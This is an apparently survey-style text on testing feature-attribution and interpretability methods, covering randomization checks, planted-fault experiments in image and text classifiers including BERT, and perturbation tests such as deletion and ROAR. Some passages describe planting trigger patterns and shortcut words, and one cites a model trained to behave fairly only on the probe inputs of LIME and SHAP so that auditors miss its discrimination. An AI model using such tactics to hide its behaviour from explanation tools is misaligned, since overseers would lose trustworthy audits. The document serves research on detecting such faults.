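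Numerical error in integrated gradients can also distort randomization scores. Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a limited number of points. A randomized image network can be much less smooth than a trained one, which makes the approximation worse, so part of the change in the map may come from calculation error. Using more points reduces this error, as does replacing the ReLU units with a smoother function.

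Object detectors find several objects in an image and draw a box around each. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, randomized three of them and computed maps both for the named class and for the position of the box. They then judged the maps of 15 images by eye, using six criteria. A method lost points, for example, if the random detector's map looked like the output of an edge detector, and gained points if the texture changed. The highest possible score was 7:

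| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

SmoothGrad, which averages the maps over noisy inputs, did not change any of these scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method, which fits the table. They also call EfficientDet-D0 the most interpretable of the three detectors, but a randomization test cannot show that.

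Guided backpropagation gets the top score on EfficientDet-D0 because it is the same as the gradient on this detector, which has no ReLU units.

An artefact of a network's design can raise the similarity score, just as noise can lower it. With random weights, Faster R-CNN's guided backpropagation maps showed a checkerboard pattern, and SSIM rated them as similar to the original maps even when the grid had moved across the image. The test is also hard to apply without a fixed threshold. The paper's text counts every method as passing the model randomization test, but its captions describe Faster R-CNN as failing.

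### Random controls for features inside language models

Researchers have extended the same idea from attribution to methods for finding meaningful features inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a combination of a few features from the many thousands it has learned. A feature might be active on legal terms, for example. To evaluate the features, researchers have another language model describe each one from examples, then use the description to predict where the feature will be active. If it predicts well, they count the feature as interpretable.

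In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The interpretability scores for the trained and random models were similar in many settings, especially with the larger models. As a control, they replaced the trained model's usual word vectors with random noise, and the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

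Their explanation resembles the argument about MNIST digits. Each word or idea appears only occasionally in text, and a random network may preserve this structure. If so, a feature that responds to one particular word describes the random network correctly, though trivially. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different words activated each feature. Features in the random models mostly responded to one word or a few, while those in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. The score did not reflect this difference, so the finding is stronger evidence against the score than against sparse autoencoders.

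In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that an autoencoder could score well without finding the right features. They kept the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, the directions that represent the features stayed close to their random starting values. Such restricted autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and matched them on a test of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data.

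*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making random controls a routine part of interpretability research. In the experiment behind the title, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis detected brain activity related to emotion. The paper recommends running the same analysis on several networks with random weights and checking whether the trained network's result stands out. Twenty random networks are enough for a conventional significance test, because if the trained network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. This gives the yes-or-no reading a clearer threshold, at least for results that training should increase.

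Researchers can also use narrower controls. Randomizing a single block of layers tests whether a result depends on that block, and comparing against a partly trained network shows whether the result appeared early in training. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating random networks a low bar. Several incompatible explanations may fit the same trained network equally well, and all of them could pass this test.

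## Experiments with faults planted in the model

Randomization tests compare attribution maps with each other because nobody has the correct map. Experimenters can avoid this problem by making a faulty model on purpose. If they paste a tag onto every X-ray of one class and the network comes to rely on it, they know that the tag should get high scores. The correct map is the one that is faithful to the model, even if the model has learned the wrong relationships, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines it the same way.

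A typical experiment has three steps:

1. Put a known fault into the training data, the weights or the input.
2. Confirm, without using attribution, that the model has the fault.
3. Compute attribution maps and see whether they reveal it.

Experimenters can easily neglect to confirm that the network uses the planted tag. If it doesn't, a map that leaves the tag out is correct, but the experimenter would count it as a failure.

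### Four faults in image classifiers

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted one example of each kind of fault on their list and tested up to 15 attribution methods. Most of the experiments used a small convolutional network that classifies images as birds or dogs, with 94% accuracy when it has no planted fault.

To create the spurious signal, they pasted every bird onto a photograph of sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then classified pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The team compared the attribution maps for 190 images against two targets. In the strict target, every background pixel has the full score and every animal pixel has zero. The relaxed target is the map that the same method produces for the background alone, with the area where the animal would be blanked out.

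Similarity to the relaxed target, measured by SSIM, ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. Against the strict target, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two scored below 0.1. These were SmoothGrad Squared, which squares the SmoothGrad scores, and VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between the noisy copies. They probably scored low because squaring lets a few large scores dominate, so most of the background looks nearly blank. VarGrad had the best score on the relaxed target.

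The relaxed target is too easy because it comes from the method under test. An edge detector would score well on it, since bamboo stalks have the same edges with or without a dog in front. The strict scores are better evidence. The gradient reached 0.62 and integrated gradients 0.70, while random noise scored almost zero. The maps put weight on the background, as Adebayo and colleagues conclude.

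The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The team flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, which lowered test accuracy to 88%. For each mislabelled image, they compared the faulty network's map with the map from a network trained on the same image with the right label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. As with the shuffled digits, the faulty network's maps may still be correct, because a network can memorize a wrong label from the same features that would support the right one.

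The team simulated damaged weights by resetting the layers of VGG-16 to random values, starting from the output. The maps of guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and some versions of LRP hardly changed while only the upper layers were random, as the proofs about such methods predict. But an engineer can notice this fault without a map, because a classifier with a random output layer gets almost everything wrong. The people who judged such a model in the same study rejected it because of the labels it predicted.

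The last fault was an unfamiliar input. Adebayo and colleagues took pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and computed maps for networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. They compared these with maps from a network trained on clothing:

| Network that received the clothing pictures | Gradient: SSIM | Gradient: rank correlation | Guided backpropagation: SSIM | Guided backpropagation: rank correlation |
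|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on digits | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Trained on birds and dogs | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The gradient maps of the right and wrong networks look moderately alike, even though their pixel rankings are unrelated. A program could detect the difference, but only with a reference map from a network trained on clothing, which an engineer using the wrong network would presumably not have.

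Engineers need attribution maps more for spurious signals than for the other three faults. Wrong labels and damaged weights lower accuracy, but a network that relies on the background does well on any test image with the usual background, so its test results look fine. Most later experiments have therefore planted spurious signals.

### Making the network depend on the planted signal

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that the bird and dog experiment doesn't show that the network ignored the animal. They trained a network on the same data, and it was accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together. The 97% result therefore shows only that the background was enough for the network, and a correct map could include both the background and the animal. Cutting out the animal also leaves a hole in the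 shape of a dog or a bird, and the outline of that hole gives information about which animal was there.

Their remedy is to make the rest of the image useless for predicting the label. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add an artefact, such as a watermark, according to the new label. A two-class classifier that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, the new labels are random, and the chance that such a classifier gets 190 or more of 200 test images right is less than one in 10⁴⁰. A network that does this well must therefore be using the artefact.

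Zhou and colleagues also include in the correct area every place that any version of the artefact could occupy. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. The network may recognise a negative image by the empty space at the top, and high scores there would be correct.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, such as two kinds of tern. The artefacts were a watermark, blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. For the roughly 70 networks with a test accuracy above 95%, they measured the share of the total absolute score that fell inside the correct area, which they expected to be close to 100%.

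None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in areas that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have scored 40%. The methods were often better at marking a watermark that was present than the empty space where one was missing, so a map may mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction.

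Expecting nearly 100% is too strict, at least for the gradient. High accuracy proves that the predicted class depends on the artefact, but the class score can still depend on other pixels. In an image of 100 pixels, for example, the 40 pixels of the artefact might each have a gradient of 3, and the other 60 might have gradients of 1 or −1 at random. The effects of the 60 mostly cancel, so they almost never change the label and the network can be nearly perfect. But the artefact's share of the absolute score is only 120 out of 180, or 67%.

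Other results count more strongly against the methods. As a network learns to use the artefact, its accuracy rises, and the artefact's share should rise too. The share rose clearly only for SHAP with the watermark, and the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and artefact. SHAP also gave larger watermarks a higher share, although the network was using the small ones as well. No method was reliable for artefacts that are hard to see, which are the ones engineers need the most help with.

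Zhou and colleagues also varied r, so that the birds themselves became informative again. The Shapley value gives a minimum for the artefact's share of the attribution. If r = 0.8 and the network is perfect, the artefact alone raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. If the image's other features already allow an accuracy of 0.8, adding the artefact gains 0.2. The average of these gains is 0.35 out of a total of 0.5, so the artefact should get at least 70% of the attribution. In general, the minimum share is 1.5 − r. SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values, and its share for the watermark did fall as r rose, but its shares for the other artefacts showed no such trend.

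### Tags, stripes and blur

Another way to confirm that a model relies on a signal is to add the signal to images and see whether the predictions change. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* for three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and identifying a dog's breed. They planted a text tag, two vertical stripes or a blurred background, always in the images of a single class. For instance, they put a hospital's initials on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

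To compute their spurious score, they take images that don't contain the signal and that the network assigns to a class other than the one that had the signal in training. They add the signal to each image and measure the fraction that the network now assigns to that class. If 180 of 200 images switch, the score is 0.9. They count a network as faulty if it scores above 0.85 for a signal, and as sound if it scores below 0.1 for every signal and class.

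They then made three comparisons, all with SSIM:

- **Known signal:** how closely the faulty network's map of an image with the signal matches an ideal map, which marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- **False alarm:** how closely the sound network's map of such an image resembles the faulty network's map, or the ideal map. A high value is bad, because the map suggests a fault that the network doesn't have.
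- **Cause for concern:** how alike the two networks' maps are for an image without the signal. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would warn an engineer who has only clean images.

These are the results for the tag, with each cell giving the values for hands, knees and dogs:

| Method | Known signal | False alarm (match to the ideal map) | False alarm (match to the faulty network's map) | Cause for concern |
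|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.73 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 |

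Guided backpropagation did badly in the 2018 randomization tests, but it marks a known tag better than any other method here. It is also the most prone to false alarms on all three tasks. Both results make sense for a method that partly redraws the image, because a tag's sharp edges show up in the map whether or not the network uses the tag. Its clean maps may also raise its scores, since the ideal map is blank except for the tag and SSIM rates blank areas as similar.

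To tell whether a network is faulty, an engineer needs the tag to stand out more in maps from faulty networks than in maps from sound ones. The faulty network's match to the ideal map minus the sound network's is 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07 for guided backpropagation, but 0.09, 0.09 and −0.05 for the gradient. The negative value is for the dogs, where the gradient marked the tag more clearly in the networks that did not depend on it. By this measure guided backpropagation is no worse than the other methods, but the difference between faulty and sound networks is small for all four, so an engineer who sees a highlighted tag in a single map can't tell which kind of network produced it.

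However, some of the false alarms may be faithful explanations. A spurious score below 0.1 means the tag rarely moves an image into the class in question. The tag may still affect the network's output slightly without changing the predicted class, and a faithful explanation would then give it some attribution.

No method marked the blur well. Similarity to the ideal map ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across methods and tasks. The size of the blurred area probably does not explain the low scores, because the gradient had reached 0.62 in 2020 against a target that also covered the whole background. Blur removes detail, and a map that responds to edges has little to highlight in a smooth area.

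### Signals that nobody suspects

In the experiments so far, the experimenter knew what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues argue that in real work the spurious signal is usually unknown, and that engineers then can't rely on the maps to detect it. Their evidence is the cause-for-concern column, which covers the case where an engineer sees only images without the tag.

The numbers support this for guided backpropagation. Its maps for the faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75, so the faulty network's map looks much like a normal one. For the other three methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or close to it on Adebayo and colleagues' own scale. The two networks' maps therefore do differ, even on clean images, but the fault may not be the cause. Gradient maps are noisy, and the maps of two sound networks trained from different random starting weights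 might differ just as much. Without that comparison, the low similarity doesn't show whether the maps contain a warning of the fault.

The conclusion still holds for a more practical reason. An engineer checking whether a network is sound has no sound version to compare it with. If an X-ray has no tag, its attribution map can't show a suspicious score on one. At best the map looks odd, and the engineer has to guess why.

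But an engineer can also use images that aren't clean. If every X-ray of one class has a tag, a random sample of the training data will include many tagged images, and their maps may show high scores on the tag. To confirm a suspected signal, Adebayo and colleagues similarly recommend choosing images that contain it and computing the map for the associated class. Browsing could also reveal a tag that nobody had suspected, if someone notices it, but it would not reveal the blur.

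The 2020 study suggested that other kinds of explanation might do better, and the 2022 study tested two of them. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur, and the scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal a fault. The second method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. It placed more images with the signal near the top, but only when the image being explained also had the signal. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a program that cuts images into segments and proposes its own concepts, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur. All of these methods depend on a person or program first identifying the right thing to test.

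### Networks that combine several regions

A tag is a simple fault because the answer depends on one small area. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) tested ten methods on networks that follow more complicated rules. Their images are black squares with up to three randomly placed white objects: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. One rule gives the label 1 only if both boxes are present. In another, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise.

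Because the images are artificial, Kim and colleagues could make as many as they liked for every combination of objects and check that the network followed the intended rule. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on new images of every combination. To score a map, they divided the area it shares with the correct objects by the area that either covers, and counted the map as correct if the result was above 0.5. If the two areas are the same size, more than two thirds of each must overlap.

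When a single object determined the label, most methods did reasonably well on average, although they all failed on some images and got worse as more irrelevant objects appeared. When the network combined several objects, no method reached 0.5. The maps often highlighted irrelevant objects, and maps from networks with different rules looked alike. The gradient and Grad-CAM also had clear failures, even though both pass the randomization tests. This confirms experimentally that a method can pass those tests and still give the wrong explanation. The team found similar patterns with deeper networks, and the worst failures became more severe when they replaced the black background with natural scenes.

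Some of the difficulty comes from the form of the explanation. A list of scores cannot express a conditional rule such as "the large box matters only if the small box is there." Other rules depend on an object being absent, and a missing box has no pixels to highlight. Even if a map marked exactly the right objects, the engineer would still have to work out the rule.

### Shortcuts in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted faults in text classifiers. They added training examples to datasets of film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the added examples, invented marker words that don't occur in the original data determined the label. In the simplest of the three kinds of shortcut they tested, a single marker determines the label. In the second, a marker counts only if another marker is also present, and in the third, the order of two markers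 matters. The experiments were motivated by real faults, since some review classifiers rely on phrases like "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the text.

The extra examples made the training data 20% larger, so the networks still had to learn the original task. Their accuracy on ordinary text fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. They also learned to use the markers. On new texts with markers, they were right at least 99.7% of the time, while networks trained on the original data were right half the time, as if guessing.

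Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of the top-ranked words that were markers. They looked at the top word for shortcuts with one marker and at the top two for the others. Three datasets and three shortcuts gave nine tests for each network. BERT was one of the networks, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word:

| Method | Precision on BERT | Precision on the LSTM |
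|---|---|---|
| Gradient, using the length of each word's gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, using the average of its numbers | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, best baseline for BERT, "unknown word" baseline for the LSTM | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies, replacing words with "unknown word" | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

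The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how software turns each word's list of gradients into one score. If the list is (3, −3), its length as a vector is about 4.2, but its average is 0. On BERT, using the average instead of the length made a nearly perfect method almost useless. For integrated gradients, changing the baseline from a "mask" symbol to a "padding" symbol lowered the precision on one test from 0.71 to 0.14.

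A method's reputation is therefore of little help unless you know how someone ran it. Results for simple faults also don't carry over to slightly harder ones. On the LSTM, gradient times input found the single marker every time in all three datasets, but with two markers in long film reviews, its precision fell to 0.35. The paper reports only one training run for each case, so small differences mean little, but the differences here are large.

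Zhou and colleagues also planted shortcuts in text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. Because the labels were random, the network they trained could reach its accuracy of over 97% only by using the articles. They examined its attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text. Many people read these weights as an explanation. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so anyone reading the weights that way would have concluded that the articles hardly mattered.

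### Newer designs and language models

Most of these experiments compare a faulty network with a sound one. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, follow a network as it acquires the fault. They continue training an already trained network on images with a small trigger pattern, all labelled as one class. They save the network at intervals and measure how strongly each saved version predicts that class when the trigger is present, and how much of the trigger lies among the top 10% of the attribution map's scores. If a method is faithful, the two measurements should rise together. In one example, their correlation was 0.979 for the gradient and 0.607 for LIME.

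This design doesn't require knowing exactly what share of the attribution the trigger should receive. But a correlation ignores the size of the change. If the highlighted part of the trigger grew from 1% to 5% in step with the prediction, the correlation would be perfect, yet an engineer would not notice the trigger on the map.

Researchers have also planted spurious features in the training data of large language models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) puts them in either 10% or 90% of the data for post-training, the further training that a language model receives after learning from general text. For example, a date may accompany the correct answers in training without having anything to do with why they are correct. The study tests whether the models still answer well on data unlike the training examples, in tasks that include answering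 questions about a document and solving mathematics problems. Models like these would suit a test of attribution maps, since the experimenter knows which words should receive high scores. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses another kind of evidence. Like earlier studies, it removes parts of the prompt and measures how the output changes.

### How far planted faults resemble natural ones

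Planted signals usually predict the label perfectly. For example, every bird had the sky behind it. Natural shortcuts mostly have exceptions, and *UNMASK* (2026) uses these exceptions to check whether a text classifier relies on a cue. It collects real examples that contain the cue but whose correct label differs from the one it suggests. If the classifier wrongly predicts the suggested label for 30% of them, but for only 8% of texts without the cue, it may be relying on the cue. This comparison works on faults that nobody planted, but it is weaker evidence than the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues, because texts with the cue may differ from other texts in other ways. The paper uses it only to select cues for closer testing.

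Planted signals are also easy to outline. Most studies use tags, boxes or single words because the experimenter needs to know where the correct area is. If a network recognised the make of a scanner from a slight change in contrast over the whole image, there would be no specific area to highlight, and a correct map might show no recognisable pattern. Among the planted image signals, the blur comes closest to this, and every method that Adebayo and colleagues tried failed on it.

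An invented marker planted in text has no meaning except as a shortcut, so the experimenter knows it is spurious. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes natural shortcuts, including relying too heavily on names and topical keywords. Such words often do matter to the task, so a high attribution score on one may be justified, and someone who understands the subject has to decide whether it is.

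The planted fault is easier to find on all three counts, so the failures in these experiments are more informative than the successes. A method that can't mark a blur the network certainly uses deserves little trust with subtler signals. If it marks a planted tag, it may do the same for a real tag in a similar network, but not necessarily for anything else. However, the random labels of Zhou and colleagues leave a network with nothing to learn except the artefact, which no real dataset does, and an attribution method might behave differently on a network that has also learned something useful. Bastings and colleagues avoid this by mixing their markers into a real task.

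Zhou and colleagues suggest using planted faults in a dry run. Before relying on an attribution method, a developer trains a network that is certain to use a known feature and checks that the method highlights it. Using the same data and the same kind of network as in the real project removes most of the doubts that come with applying results from other people's experiments. A dry run also tests the details that mattered so much on BERT, such as the baseline and the way of combining scores. It covers only the faults the developer thinks of planting, and it needs a second network without the fault to show how often the method raises a false alarm.

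## Tests that change the input

A perturbation test works on the model an engineer already has, whereas planting a fault requires training another one. The test alters the features that an attribution map ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. If the ranking is right, altering these features should change the output more than altering others. Binder and colleagues used one such test, occlusion, and found that it ranks attribution methods differently than randomization does.

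### Deletion and insertion

The two best-known versions are deletion and insertion. Deletion starts from the full input and removes features one at a time, from highest score to lowest. Insertion starts from an input with the features removed, such as a heavily blurred copy, and adds them back in the same order. As Sarpong and Commey explain, a faithful ranking should make the model's output fall faster under deletion and rise faster under insertion than a random order would.

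Take the model f(x) = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.15x₃ + 0.05x₄ and the input (1, 1, 1, 1), and let 0 stand for a removed feature. One map ranks the features correctly and another ranks them in reverse. The output then changes like this:

| Features changed so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, correct order | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Deletion, reverse order | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
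| Deletion, average of all orders | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Insertion, correct order | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Insertion, reverse order | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The area under the curve summarizes each row as one number. In the deletion test, it is 0.31 for the correct order, 0.50 for a random one and 0.69 for the reverse, so lower is better. In the insertion test, it is 0.69 for the correct order and 0.31 for the reverse.

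The two tests agree here because each feature adds a fixed amount. They can disagree when features duplicate each other. Suppose a network recognises a class by either of two watermarks, x₁ and x₂. Its output is the larger of the two, and it ignores x₃ and x₄. Deleting one watermark changes nothing, but inserting one restores the whole output. A map that ranks x₁ first, then x₃, then x₂ therefore gets a perfect insertion score but a worse deletion score than a map that ranks both watermarks first.

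Deletion tests have many variants. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) describes a metric that averages the fall in output over all deletion steps, starting from either the highest or the lowest scores. Another metric alters one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's score with the change in output. For text, researchers often remove the top-scoring words all at once, or keep only those words.

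All of these tests require choosing what to put in place of a removed feature. A black patch may remove a white ball well, but it does nothing to a black one.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with a third of its pixels replaced by grey is unlike anything in the training data. If the output falls, the replaced pixels may have held important information, or the network may be responding unpredictably to an unfamiliar image.

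Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy can fall because altered images differ from the training images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because the altered images were unfamiliar.

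In such conditions, a random ranking can beat a real one. He and colleagues give the example of a network that looks for security flaws in computer code. Deleting the 20% of words that the gradient ranked highest lowered the network's score by 72.33 percentage points, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88.13 points. Integrated gradients did about as well as the gradient with a very different set of words. Random deletion also did better than most attribution methods on two collections of colour photographs, although the test did separate good methods from poor ones on the simpler MNIST digits.

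He and colleagues also ran a program that detects unusual inputs on CIFAR-10, one of the photograph collections. It flagged 10% of the original images, 64% of those with deleted pixels, and 99.99% of those showing only the top-ranked pixels on a black background.

An attribution map isn't necessarily wrong if deleting the pixels it ranks highest affects the network less than deleting random pixels. Random deletion scatters damage over the whole image, which may disturb a network more than removing one compact object does.

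Altered inputs can even hide a fault in a model, because they differ from real data. Sarpong and Commey cite an attack on LIME and SHAP, which compute their scores from altered inputs. The attackers trained a model that discriminates on real data but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that the two methods create, so the explanations make the model look fair. One remedy is to fill the gaps in altered inputs with realistic content from a generative model, such as plausible lung tissue in an X-ray. The result then also depends on the generative model, which somebody has to check too.

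### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels replaced.

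The replacement colour is now a normal part of the training data. If accuracy still drops sharply, the missing pixels must have held information that the remaining ones lacked.

The team applied ROAR to ImageNet and to datasets of bird and food photographs, and trained five networks on each altered version. They compared the attribution methods with a random choice of pixels and an edge detector. The gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than the random choice. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages, while SmoothGrad Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. However, these two methods matched the strict target worst when Adebayo and colleagues planted sky and bamboo backgrounds.

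ROAR can be criticized for testing only retrained networks, never the original. Hooker and colleagues answer that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. This is reasonable, because if no new network can do as well without those pixels, the original probably needed them. They admit that the result is harder to interpret when accuracy doesn't drop, since the pixels may have been useless or other pixels may have contained the same information. If the information was duplicated, they expect accuracy to drop suddenly once the last copy is removed.

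The second case matters most for debugging. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital tag, although the lungs also show the disease. A faithful map marks the tag, and ROAR blanks it out. A new network trained on the altered images can then learn from the lungs, or even from the blank patch where the tag was. Accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful map gets a poor score.

Hooker and colleagues support retraining with an experiment that shows the same problem. They created data with 16 features, only four of which contain information about the label, and removed the 12 uninformative features first. The original linear model quickly lost accuracy, whereas retrained models kept theirs until 75% of the features were gone. They concluded that testing without retraining had wrongly given a terrible ranking a good score.

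But their formula adds a shared disturbance to all 16 features, which makes the 12 uninformative ones suppressor variables. The best linear model uses them to cancel the disturbance, as x₁ − x₂ did in the earlier example. The original model fails without them because it depends on them, but a retrained model can cancel the disturbance using the other four. Both results are therefore correct, since deletion tests which features the model uses and ROAR tests which features the data makes necessary for prediction. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same distinction, describing ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

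ROAR also seems to favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a separate ROAR run on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP for neural networks, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Methods with smooth maps, such as Grad-CAM, did best, and the paper's own method matched them once its maps were smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and a related test, ROAD.

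ROAR probably favours blurred maps because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If a speckled map marks every second pixel of a bird's beak for removal, a network can still recognise the beak from the remaining pixels, but a smooth map marks the whole beak. Blur therefore has an unfair advantage on ROAR, and noise gets the best score on the randomization test, so a method can do well on either test for the wrong reason.

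### How consistently the metrics rank methods

Without a correct map, nobody can check directly whether a perturbation metric measures faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues tested whether the metrics give consistent results, an easier question borrowed from psychological testing. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which reached 86% accuracy, and computed maps with four attribution methods and an edge detector. They scored the maps by deleting pixels from the highest score down, by deleting them from the lowest score up, and by the correlation that uses one pixel at a time. For each metric, they replaced pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

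They looked for three kinds of agreement:

- **Between images:** does the metric put the attribution methods in the same order for every image?
- **Between methods:** do the images on which one method scores badly also get low scores with the others?
- **Between metrics:** do different metrics agree about the maps of a given method?

They measured the first kind with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha,

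α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed between the images' rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. If the rankings are the same for every image, α is 1. If Dₒ is 0.4 and Dₑ is 0.5, α is only 0.2, and the ranking on the next image is largely unpredictable.

Tomsett and colleagues found that the metrics could be unreliable for individual maps, that details such as the replacement colour significantly affected the results, and that the metrics measured different things. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, the method that ranks highest on one metric often ranks lowest on another. The experiment used one network and very small images, so the amount of disagreement may differ in other settings.

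Rankings of methods may differ between images for a real reason, since one method may suit pictures of ships and another pictures of frogs. A ranking that changes with the replacement colour is harder to justify, because the network and the maps are the same. If a paper reports only one metric with one replacement, a different choice may have put another method first.

Even a consistent metric may not be valid. A metric that always ranked the blurriest map first would be perfectly consistent. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which adapts two of these tests, therefore treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for a valid metric.

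### Perturbation tests in three studies from 2026

Researchers now use these tests on much more than photographs. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) tests attribution scores for a network that predicts 16 days of grocery sales from the previous 90. He drew 30 series at random from 174,685 combinations of shop and product. For each series he masked parts of the input (deletion) or revealed them (insertion), first in order of their attribution scores and then in random order. The average gap between the curves for the two orders was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion. Both gaps favoured the attribution scores, and chance would rarely produce gaps this large.

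But the gaps varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44. If the gaps followed a bell curve, the attribution order would do worse than random on about 18% of series for deletion and 27% for insertion. As Kechyn acknowledges, the result supports the method on average and does not show that it explains every series equally well. An engineer investigating one odd forecast would need to run the test on that forecast.

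Random order is also easy to beat on sales data. Recent days probably matter more than days three months ago, so a ranking that put the latest days first might beat it too, without using the model. That ranking would be a useful control, as the edge detector is for images.

Kechyn proposes a method that reveals groups of inputs in a fixed order and credits each group with the resulting change in the forecast. But the test ranks single positions and depends on a randomly drawn SHAP background, so it seems to evaluate the SHAP scores that the paper uses for its pictures rather than the proposed method.

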